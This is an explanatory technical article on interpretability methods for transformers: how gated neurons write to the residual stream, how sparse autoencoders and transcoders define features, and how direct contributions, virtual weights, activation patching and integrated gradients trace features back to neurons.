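# Tracing learned features to neurons with attribution methods, and measuring how neurons are reused

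## Neurons, learned features and the link between them

Feature-to-neuron attribution methods are used to find which parts of a neural network produce a given pattern in its internal activity. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs, and are mostly applied to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Researchers describe a transformer's activity in terms of neurons, which are units of the network itself, and learned features, which are directions in the network's activity that a second, separately trained model finds. People can often name what a feature responds to, such as European surnames or refusals. Features are easier to interpret, but neurons do part of the network's computing. Attribution methods connect the two by scoring how much each neuron contributed to a feature.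 The neurons with high scores form a circuit for that feature. Neuron reuse is the repeated appearance of the same neurons across many circuits, which researchers can count.

### How a neuron writes to the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one token at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a layer as two additions. The attention block adds its output to the incoming vector, then the MLP block computes its own output from that sum and adds it too. At any depth, the vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier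 blocks have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, we can trace parts of any vector in it to the blocks that added them.

The output of an MLP block splits further, into the contributions of its neurons. Most current models use gated neurons, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out how the common SwiGLU version works. The model first rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size; call the result x. The neuron has two reading vectors, p (the "gate" weights) and q (the "up" weights), and takes the dot product of x with each, which measures how far x points in that direction:

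g = p · x  and  u = q · x

It then passes g through a curve called Swish, defined as Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)), and multiplies the result by u:

a = Swish(g) × u

The number a is the neuron's activation. Finally, the neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's write vector, one column of the block's final weight matrix (the down projection).

Training fixes w, so only a changes from input to input. A neuron can push strongly or weakly along w, or in the opposite direction, but in no other direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Some model families need a small correction. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that Gemma 2 replaces Swish with a similar curve called GELU, and that an extra set of normalisation weights rescales each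 coordinate of the column before it reaches the residual stream. The rescaled vector is the one to use for tracing.

The activation can be negative because u can have either sign. Swish leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. With g = 4 and u = −3, Swish gives about 3.9 and the activation is about −11.8, so the neuron subtracts a multiple of its write vector. Swish is also slightly negative for mildly negative inputs, which gives the activation the opposite sign to u. At g = −1, Swish is about −0.27, so u = −3 gives a small positive activation of about 0.8.

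The dip can matter. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a gated neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B. Its write vector points towards the word "again", and from the weights they expected mostly positive activations. Instead, 67.7% of activations had a positive g and a negative u, so the neuron was usually pushing against "again". The cases that made sense to a reader were the 17.34% where both g and u were negative. The strongest of these activations often fell where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once". A tool that recorded only the largest activations of either sign would have missed these cases.

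The sign of a neuron's activation a has no meaning on its own. Reversing the signs of both q and w changes the sign of a but leaves the neuron's effect on the residual stream unchanged. Tracing therefore has to follow the product a × w.

### How a dictionary turns an activation into features

Features come from a dictionary, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), that a researcher trains on activations from the model under study. SAEs can be trained on activations from different parts of the model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the residual stream, MLP block outputs and attention block outputs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained theirs on the neuron activations inside an MLP.

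Take an activation vector h from one of these places. For each feature the SAE has an encoder vector and a bias, and it computes a feature score:

score = (encoder vector · h) + bias

A selection rule then determines which features are active and sets the others to zero. Each feature also has a decoder vector, its direction in the dictionary. To reconstruct h, the SAE multiplies each active feature's strength by its decoder vector, then adds the results and a constant. The SAE is trained to reconstruct h closely while keeping the number of active features small. A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can point in different directions. The encoder vector determines when the feature is active, so it is the one that matters for explaining an activation.

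Three selection rules are in common use. Suppose four features have scores of 5.0, 2.0, 0.3 and −1.2:

| Rule | Scores that survive | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Every positive score | 5.0, 2.0 and 0.3 |
| TopK, with k = 2 | The k largest scores, if positive | 5.0 and 2.0 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds of 1.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 1.0 | Every score above that feature's own threshold | 5.0 |

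SAEs first used ReLU. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that a feature's score is often slightly positive when the feature is absent, and ReLU keeps these false positives. Lowering the bias removes them, but it also makes the SAE underestimate the feature when it is present. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this by first selecting which features are active, then leaving their strength unchanged. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that TopK gave better reconstructions than ReLU for the same number of active features, and *Jumping Ahead* found that JumpReLU was as good as TopK or slightly better on Gemma 2 9B.

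The rule affects what "active" means in a trace. Whether a feature is active depends only on its own score under ReLU or JumpReLU, but also on other features' scores under TopK. In the example, if the scores of the last two features rose above 2.0, the second feature would become inactive even though its inputs had not changed. A neuron can therefore deactivate a TopK feature by raising the scores of other features, without changing that feature's own score.

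No SAE reconstructs h perfectly, and the difference between h and its reconstruction is called the reconstruction error. The model uses this part of h in its computation, but no feature accounts for it. One way to judge the error's size is to replace h with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that doing this to the residual stream with TopK SAEs raised the model's prediction loss by 0.28 to 0.52 with 20 active features per token, and by 0.07 to 0.13 with 160. He et al. found that allowing more active features generally improved this measure but hardly changed the share of variance that the SAE explained. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that the features capture what the model uses.

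A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reproducing its own input. It replaces the block's neurons with a wider layer of features, few of which are active at a time, that together approximate the neurons' combined output.

### Why researchers turned from neurons to features

Early interpretability work studied neurons one at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the neuron doctrine in neuroscience, which holds that single nerve cells are the basic units of the nervous system. But many artificial neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to, or contribute, several unrelated concepts. Bricken and colleagues give the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In their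 own small language model, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, with the combinations overlapping. Overlap causes interference when many features are active at once, but if each feature is rare, few are active together and the network can usually tell them apart. Anthropic researchers showed in 2022 that superposition can arise in small artificial networks during ordinary training, and dictionaries soon became a popular way to recover the overlapping features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer.

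A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. So a neuron that fires for two unrelated features does not establish that the network represents more features than it has neurons.

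The case against neurons has been in dispute since October 2026. Cammarata, who helped find one of the founding examples of superposition, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread that example and that most neurons in modern models have one main function. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) answered that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly intact. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. On that view, a dictionary for the residual stream would still be useful even if every neuron were easy to interpret.

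### From an active feature back to its neurons

When a feature is active on a token, we can ask which neurons made it active. Answers to two more familiar questions can be mistaken for an answer to this one. The first is which inputs activate the feature, which researchers usually determine by running a large body of text through the model and reading the passages where the feature is strongest. The second is how the feature affects the model's output, which they test by changing the feature's strength and observing how the output changes.

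He and colleagues studied refusals using learned features, without referring to neurons. They took a harmful request followed by a refusal, looked for features that were active often and strongly on the tokens of the refusal, and then used selected features to push the model towards refusing. This shows where such features are active and that they can change the model's behaviour, but not how the model came to activate them. Two features could be active on much the same text and have similar effects even if different neurons drive them.

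The list of candidate neurons depends on where the dictionary is applied. For an SAE on the output of one MLP block, only that block's neurons write directly into the vector the SAE receives. For an SAE on the residual stream, every neuron in every earlier layer is a candidate, because it may have contributed to the feature directly or influenced a later neuron that did. Attention can also bring in contributions from earlier tokens. A transcoder feature depends on the input of an MLP block, so the neurons that activate it are in the layers before that block, and the neurons it imitates do not affect it.

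We have to test whether the answer is short enough to be useful. Dunefsky and colleagues were pessimistic because SAE features tend to be dense combinations of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. This was one of their reasons for using transcoders. They also point out that an explanation found on one input may not hold on the next. In their example, an earlier feature for Polish surnames is important for activating a later feature on one sentence, but a feature for English surnames might activate it on another. Likewise, a circuit of neurons traced on one input describes one way of activating the feature, and there may be others.

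Most published circuit studies trace an output of the model, such as the score of a particular next word, rather than a learned feature. The techniques largely apply to a feature's score in the middle of the network too, but how well they work on outputs does not necessarily show how well they work on features.

### Three kinds of reuse

"Reuse" can refer to different comparisons, and a high count in one of them says little about the others.

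Reuse across features means that the same neuron appears in the circuits of several features. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Its method builds each feature as a sparse combination of neurons that are active together, and in the models studied, particular combinations recurred in features with related meanings. This is evidence about which neurons make up a feature, not about which neurons caused a feature elsewhere in the network to become active. The number of circuits a neuron appears in also depends on the dictionary. A larger dictionary may split one broad feature into several narrow ones, which He and colleagues suspect happened in some of their SAEs with about 65,000 features. A neuron that drove the broad feature could then appear in several circuits, and its count would rise with no change in the network.

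Reuse across inputs of one task means that the same neuron matters each time the model does that task, such as adding two numbers, on different inputs. Here the researcher chooses the inputs and doesn't need a dictionary. A high count suggests that the model has a stable method for the task. The inputs can also differ in modality. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compares the circuits that vision-language models use for the same task when the input is an image and when it is text.

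A neuron is reused across tasks if it appears in the circuits for different tasks, so the count depends on how tasks are divided. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John", by subtracting its write vector, both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. This is reuse across inputs if recalling a fact is treated as a single task, but reuse across tasks if computer security and scripture are treated separately.

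## Reading a neuron's direct contribution to a feature

To trace a feature to its neurons, we need to measure how much each neuron contributed. The simplest measure is the direct contribution, which is the amount a neuron adds to the feature score without acting through any other neuron. In the easiest cases, we can calculate it exactly.

### Deriving the contribution

Take an SAE whose input is the list of neuron activations inside one MLP block, a₁, a₂ and so on. The feature score is then already a sum with one term per neuron:

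score = e₁a₁ + e₂a₂ + … + b

Here eₙ is the feature's encoder weight on neuron n, and b is the bias. Neuron n contributes eₙaₙ. Some SAEs first subtract a fixed vector from their input, which changes the constant term but not the neuron terms.

For an SAE on the residual stream, we split the stream at a given token into the token's starting vector x₀, the outputs of the earlier attention blocks, and aₙwₙ for every neuron in the earlier MLP blocks, where wₙ is the neuron's write vector. Taking the dot product of each part with the encoder vector e gives

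score = e · x₀ + Σ (e · attention output) + Σ aₙ(e · wₙ) + b

and therefore

direct contribution of neuron n = aₙ × (e · wₙ)

Any bias vectors in the blocks add further constants. The same formula holds for an SAE on the output of a single MLP block.

The factor e · wₙ is the same on every input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls such a fixed connection a virtual weight. It works like a weight from the neuron to the feature, although the model doesn't store this number.

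The calculation so far is exact. If the dictionary takes the stream after normalisation, which divides the whole vector by its size s, the score is no longer a simple sum, because every neuron affects s. The usual remedy is to freeze s at its value on the given input, which makes each contribution aₙ(e · wₙ)/s. (The normalisation's fixed rescaling weights can go into e.) The contributions still add up to the score, but they no longer give the exact effect of removing a neuron, because removing it would also change s. For example, if removing a neuron reduced s by 10%, every other contribution would grow by about 11%.

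We can leave the attention terms whole or trace them to earlier tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by a fixed matrix M, then adds the results together using attention weights, which determine how much each token counts. If we freeze the attention weights as well, a neuron that was active on an earlier token contributes

attention weight × aₙ × (e · Mwₙ)

through that head, again with any normalisation frozen. This accounts for the information that the head moved, but not for why it attended to that token.

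Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, applied this kind of calculation to a GPT-2 Small feature that is active inside square brackets. An earlier feature for opening brackets supplied 104.1%, 102.6% and 314.2% of its activation on three different tokens, mostly through one attention head. A share can exceed 100% because other contributions are negative. In this example, a feature for closing brackets made a negative contribution, and the 314.2% share occurred on a token just after an inner pair of brackets had closed. Ge and colleagues traced features to other features, but a neuron's share can exceed 100% for the same reason.

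Their trace also had error terms, because they described each earlier block's output with a dictionary. Each dictionary's reconstruction error ε has no interpretation but contributes e · ε to the score. Ge and colleagues removed these terms from their circuits, while Ameisen and colleagues keep them as points where the trace ends. Tracing to neurons avoids error terms for MLP blocks, because the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the block's output. The target feature's own SAE adds no error either, because its encoder acts on the real activation vector rather than the reconstruction.

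### A worked example

Suppose a feature's encoder vector is (0.6, 0.8) and three neurons have written to the stream:

| Neuron | Activation | Write vector | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0, 2) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | −0.7 |

The rest of the stream adds 0.3 and the bias is −0.5, so the score is 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.1.

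Removing neuron 1 lowers the score by 1.2, to −0.1. But if the SAE uses ReLU, the feature's activation cannot go below 0, so it falls by only 1.1, from 1.1 to 0. Removing neuron 2 alone lowers the activation by 0.8, yet removing both neurons lowers it by 1.1 rather than 1.9. Because the separate drops do not sum to the combined drop, we cannot divide the activation among the neurons by removing them one at a time.

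JumpReLU can obscure more of the difference between neurons' contributions. With a threshold of 1.0, removing either neuron 1 or neuron 2 takes the activation from 1.1 to 0, so the two look equally important even though one contributed 50% more than the other.

The score is also informative when the feature is inactive. Suppose neuron 1 is silent, so the score is −0.1 and the activation is 0. Removing neuron 2 now has no effect on the activation, even though it still adds 0.8 to the score. Neuron 3 keeps the feature inactive, since the score would be 0.6 without it. For these reasons, researchers attribute the score and apply the selection rule afterwards.

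These contributions use a baseline of zero. If neuron 1 has an average activation of 1.8, its activation of 2 is only 0.2 above average, so its contribution relative to that average is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The other 1.08 becomes part of the constant. A zero baseline is useful for breaking down the whole score, and an average baseline for finding how this input differs from the average.

### Encoder and decoder directions give different lists

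Using a feature's encoder vector in the formula identifies the neurons that raised or lowered the feature's score. Researchers often treat the decoder vector as the feature itself, but using it in the formula gives a different list, of neurons that wrote along the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction.

One reason for the difference is that features overlap. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that training shapes the encoder to measure each feature's strength while limiting interference from the others. Suppose two features have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). An encoder vector of (1, −0.75) for the first feature gives a score of 1 when only that feature is present, at strength 1, and 0 when only the second is present. A neuron that writes along (0, 1) is missing from the first feature's decoder list because it writes nothing along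 (1, 0), but it lowers that feature's score when its activation is positive.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives another reason. A transformer's activation vectors cluster around a dominant average direction. An encoder vector close to that direction would make its feature active on almost every input, so training makes most encoder vectors nearly perpendicular to it, but doesn't constrain decoder vectors in this way.

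The decoder can therefore mislead us about causes. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a feature could have a decoder vector pointing in the right direction and still almost never be active, because TopK usually selected other features instead. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) argues that two features with similar decoder vectors write in similar directions, but that this is no evidence that one activates the other. Conversely, two earlier features can together activate a later one even if neither has a decoder vector similar to its own.

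Even a feature defined as a set of neurons has separate input and output directions. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) passes features of this type through the MLP's input weights to find what activates their neurons, then through the output weights to find what those neurons write.

How much the choice matters depends on the SAE. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) found that encoder and decoder vectors are closely aligned in the SAEs it studied for Google's Gemma 2 models, so the two lists should be similar for those SAEs.

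Some SAEs remove the choice by using the same weights for both. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) used such SAEs on an image-recognition network whose later layers split into parallel branches, each with filters of a different size. Each SAE covered a whole layer, so a feature could draw on neurons in every branch. Bozoukov measured how much of each feature's vector lay on one branch's neurons. In one layer, features for parts of animals had between 0.4 and 0.6 of their size in the branch with 5×5 filters, while colour features lay largely in a branch with 1×1 filters. In the next layer down, an animal feature had about 40% of its size in the 5×5 branch.

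Bozoukov takes these figures as evidence that branches specialise, and the contrast between animal and colour features supports this. The 40% figure alone is weaker evidence. If a branch holds one eighth of a layer's neurons, the part of a random vector in that branch will have about one eighth of the vector's squared length, or about 35% of its length. The study does not compare its shares with a chance level. It also measures weights, not activations, so a neuron can count towards a feature's share even if it is inactive whenever the feature is active.

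### One input, many inputs or weights alone

The contribution aₙ × (e · wₙ) has one factor that changes with the input and one that does not. We can therefore rank neurons in three ways:

| Ranking | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One input | aₙ × (e · wₙ) | What produced the score on this token |
| Dataset average | average of aₙ, times (e · wₙ) | What usually contributes in this text |
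| Weights alone | e · wₙ | What a neuron would contribute per unit of activation |

In the worked example, the weights alone ranked neuron 2 first, neuron 3 second and neuron 1 last. On the actual input, neuron 1 contributed most and neuron 3 lowered the score. The weights did not show this because a gated neuron's activation can be negative.

A neuron's average contribution to a feature depends on which tokens are included. Ameisen and colleagues describe two averages for connections between features, and both can be applied to neurons. Expected residual attribution counts only the tokens where the target feature is active. The target-weighted version, TWERA, also gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic. Both handle inhibition poorly, because a neuron that mainly keeps a feature inactive acts on tokens that these averages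 leave out. Opposite contributions can also cancel. If a neuron adds 1 to the score on half of the tokens and subtracts 1 on the other half, its average is zero.

Another problem with TWERA is that some connections with tiny virtual weights receive high values because the two features are often active together, as Ameisen and colleagues found. *Circuit Insights* (2025) concludes that the measure depends on the dataset and doesn't reliably describe the weights.

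An analysis that uses only the weights needs no dataset and sometimes gives readable results. Dunefsky and colleagues applied the direct contribution formula to tokens instead of neurons, taking the dot product of a transcoder feature's encoder vector with the starting vector of every token in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. For one feature, the tokens with the highest values were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

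Liu and Deng applied the same idea to SAE features in Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They matched each encoder vector against the model's input tokens and each decoder vector against its output tokens, then counted the features whose best-matching tokens formed a coherent group. In the Gemma models, about a quarter of features passed the decoder test, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. The encoder test gave a similar pattern. In Llama, almost no features in the early layers passed the decoder test, but over half did in the final layer. The encoder test had high pass rates in Llama's first layers and almost no passes after the first third of the model. Liu and Deng think the difference between the models arises because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens and Llama does not. The percentages depend on their thresholds, but the patterns across layers were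 fairly stable when they varied them.

Liu and Deng also tested whether the weights predicted real effects. Setting a feature to zero changed the score of its best-matching output token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features. Another group of features strongly affected attention in the next layer. They acknowledge that these tests support only the decoder side. Setting a feature to zero shows its effects but not what activates it, so the encoder readings that matter for tracing were not causally tested in the same way.

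### Large weights that do no useful work

A large virtual weight may have no function. Many neurons and features share the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neuron-feature pairs. Their vectors cannot all be at right angles, so a neuron's write vector will overlap with the encoder vectors of unrelated features. Researchers call the resulting connections interference weights.

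Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrated interference weights in small artificial networks, one of which represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained this network twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex version, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not have separated them. Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later used a trained method to rank the weights in a similar toy model. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, which suggests that some of the interference was harmful.

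In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference weights in a trained language model. Their transformer had one layer and no normalisation, so every path was a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores. This turned a model with 2.9 million parameters into one with about 331 million virtual weights.

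One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the correct token after "IN" is "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

They scored each weight in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value. It is the more direct measure but is expensive to compute. Effectiveness is a cheaper estimate of how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

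effectiveness = ½ × average over inputs of Var(c)

Here c lists how much the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its predicted probability. A large addition to the score of a token with a very low predicted probability therefore adds little to the variance. For example, a weight that adds 3 to the score of a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045 on that input. A weight that adds only 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.1, more than 200 times as much.

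By this measure, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", and "E" rose to second place. Across the model, Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more. Some large weights were not misleading, such as the largest ones from a feature for Chinese text, which pointed to sensible tokens and were helpful. Filtering did not leave a simple model, since roughly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average.

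Their most relevant case for tracing is a feature that is strongly active only on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive input weights came from positions in the text, and the line-break token had only a small one. The position inputs arrived by two routes that almost cancelled, so reading the weights by size would wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position. Attention detected that the text was code, and large negative weights from other whitespace tokens stopped the feature from being active on them. The effective weights revealed this mechanism, in which inhibition mattered more than excitation.

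None of these weights connected a single neuron to an SAE feature, and the model was tiny, so we cannot apply the percentages to neuron tracing in a large model. But the virtual weight e · wₙ passes through the same kind of crowded stream, so we should expect interference in it too. We should treat a ranking of neurons by weights alone as a list of candidates to check against activations.

### Replacing neurons with transcoder features

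Direct contributions show which neurons raised a feature's score, but not what activated those neurons. To find that, we have to go back through each neuron's nonlinearity, which makes the effect of an earlier vector on the neuron depend on everything else the neuron receives. Gradient methods estimate that effect for one input at a time.

A transcoder offers a way around this, because the score of each of its features is a simple sum over the MLP block's input. The contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one is therefore

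activation of earlier feature × (its decoder vector · encoder vector of later feature)

An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later feature has the same form as a neuron's, with the feature's decoder vector in place of the neuron's write vector. The second factor is fixed, so the same connection applies whenever the earlier feature is active. Dunefsky and colleagues repeat this calculation backwards through the model, keeping only the largest contributions each time.

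The drawback is that the circuit now describes the transcoders rather than the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers at once. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of their test prompts. When they trace a single prompt, they add back the difference between the original MLP outputs and the transcoder's so that the two models' final outputs match exactly, but the models can still reach those outputs differently. In one case, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer, so this interaction was no longer visible.

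Ameisen and colleagues accepted these drawbacks partly because transcoders did better in their tests than neurons with weak activations removed. Later work has made neurons look more competitive. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those from SAE features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons and trained a single linear correction to their combined output. This matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

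Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They compared each feature's decoder vector with neurons' write vectors, and its encoder vector with the direction that most strongly activates each neuron. For a gated neuron, this direction is roughly the sum of its two reading vectors when the activation is positive, and their difference when it is negative. Across 13 transcoders, features that closely matched one neuron in both comparisons typically accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers, but far fewer in early ones.

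Features that were not neuron copies were less reliable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were neuron copies. They also compared how small input changes affect the outputs of an MLP block and its transcoder. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron copies alone, but only 0.05 for the remaining features. So when a late-layer transcoder circuit contains a neuron copy, we can often identify the neuron behind it, but it is less clear that the other features correspond to anything specific in the MLP.

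Transcoders find some concepts that single neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched transcoder features and neurons for matches to 1,500 two-word phrases, then checked whether the best match was active on the phrase. Transcoder features passed this check for 75.6% of the phrases, while neurons passed for almost none. In another test, a prompt about the colour red activated three polysemantic neurons in Gemma 3 4B, while the transcoder had features specifically for red that each combined two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents such features.

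## Estimating contributions that pass through later layers

A neuron's direct contribution leaves out every effect that passes through another neuron. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 helps activate a neuron in layer 8, which then writes towards a feature in layer 12. The direct formula credits only the layer 8 neuron for this effect. To credit the layer 3 neuron too, we have to estimate how a change to it would spread through the layers in between.

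Every method for estimating these contributions needs a target T, the single number to explain, and a baseline bₙ, the activation we compare with the neuron's actual activation aₙ. In most published tests, T is an output of the model, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next words, but it can also be a feature score.

### Replacing one activation at a time

The most literal method is activation patching, which researchers have used on language models since at least 2020. We run the model on the original input and on a contrasting input, and record the neuron's activation on each. Then we run the original input again, overwrite that one activation with its value from the contrasting input, and let the later layers respond:

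effect of neuron n = T(original) − T(original, with aₙ replaced by bₙ)

A positive effect means the neuron raised T. Many papers subtract in the other order, which reverses the signs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers", where the target compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. If replacing a neuron's activation on "The teacher" with its activation on "The teachers" makes "is" less likely, the neuron was contributing to the choice of the singular verb.

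Patching measures the effect exactly, but it takes one forward pass (one run of the model) per neuron. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, so patching every neuron in one of them would take that many passes for each input, and more if we patched each token separately.

Patching one neuron at a time can also miss neurons that back each other up. Take a toy function with two inputs:

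y = min(1, x₁ + x₂), with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero

The inputs add up to 2, so y is 1. If we set either x₁ or x₂ to zero, the sum falls to 1 and y does not change, so removing either one alone has an effect of zero. But if we set both to zero, y falls from 1 to 0. Something similar can happen in a transformer when several neurons carry the same signal into an operation that levels off, such as an attention weight that is already close to 1.

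### Estimating every effect from one gradient

The gradient of T with respect to a neuron is the rate at which T changes when we change the neuron's activation very slightly. One backward pass, the calculation that models also use in training, gives this rate for every neuron at once. In 2022 Neel Nanda proposed using it to approximate patching. His method, attribution patching, multiplies the change in activation by the gradient on the original input:

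estimate = (aₙ − bₙ) × ∂T/∂aₙ

The estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons there are. It is exact if T changes linearly as the activation moves from aₙ to bₙ, but otherwise it can be badly wrong. In the toy function, the sum of 2 is above the point where y levels off, so both gradients and both estimates are zero. This happens to match the result of patching each input alone. But if the function were min(1, x₁) with x₁ = 2, removing x₁ would lower y by 1, and the estimate would still be zero.

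How often this matters depends on the part of the model. Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching for SAE features and reconstruction errors on 30 sentences. The estimates were mostly good, but too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found much worse estimates for MLP outputs in a larger model, GPT-2 Large. They used 100 pairs of sentences about one person giving something to another, where the model has to name the recipient, and the estimates had almost no correlation (0.006) with the exact effects.

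### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with flat regions by taking the gradient at several points between the baseline and the actual value:

estimate = (aₙ − bₙ) × average of ∂T/∂aₙ along the path

If both inputs to the toy function grow together from 0 to 1, their sum reaches 1 halfway along. Each gradient is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so the average is 0.5 and each input receives a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the full change in y. In general, the scores add up to the total change when all the inputs to a function move together along one path, because adding up the slopes along the path recovers that change.

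There are two common ways to choose the path in a transformer. One, used by Marks and colleagues, is to blend one layer's activations between their baseline and actual values, then run the rest of the model. This has to be done separately for each layer because changing an early layer also changes the later ones. With their 10 steps, a 32-layer model would need about 320 forward and 320 backward passes.

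In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) vary the input instead. They blend the starting vectors of the original and contrasting tokens and run the whole model on each blend, so each step gives gradients for every layer. They designed the method, called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), to score the connections, or edges, between components. To score a neuron, we use the gradient with respect to its own activation. The number of passes through the model no longer depends on the number of layers, and they used only five steps.

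The two paths can give different scores. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are neurons in different layers and neither affects the other. If we move only the activations in x₁'s layer, x₂ and y both stay at 1, so x₁ gets a score of zero. x₂ also gets zero when we move only the activations in its layer. If we instead move the input and both neurons grow in step with it, each gets 0.5. Integrated gradients over activations can therefore miss redundancy between layers.

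Arora and colleagues point out that moving the input has its own flaw, because EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the neuron's activation, as if the activation had changed at a steady rate. For example, if a neuron is silent for the first half of the path and then rises steadily to 1, and the target is the square of its activation, the gradient averages 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. EAP-IG therefore attributes 0.5 to the neuron, even though the target rose by 1. Conductance, an older method from 2019, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step. It gives the correct total of 1, but Arora and colleagues note that recent benchmarks have not used it.

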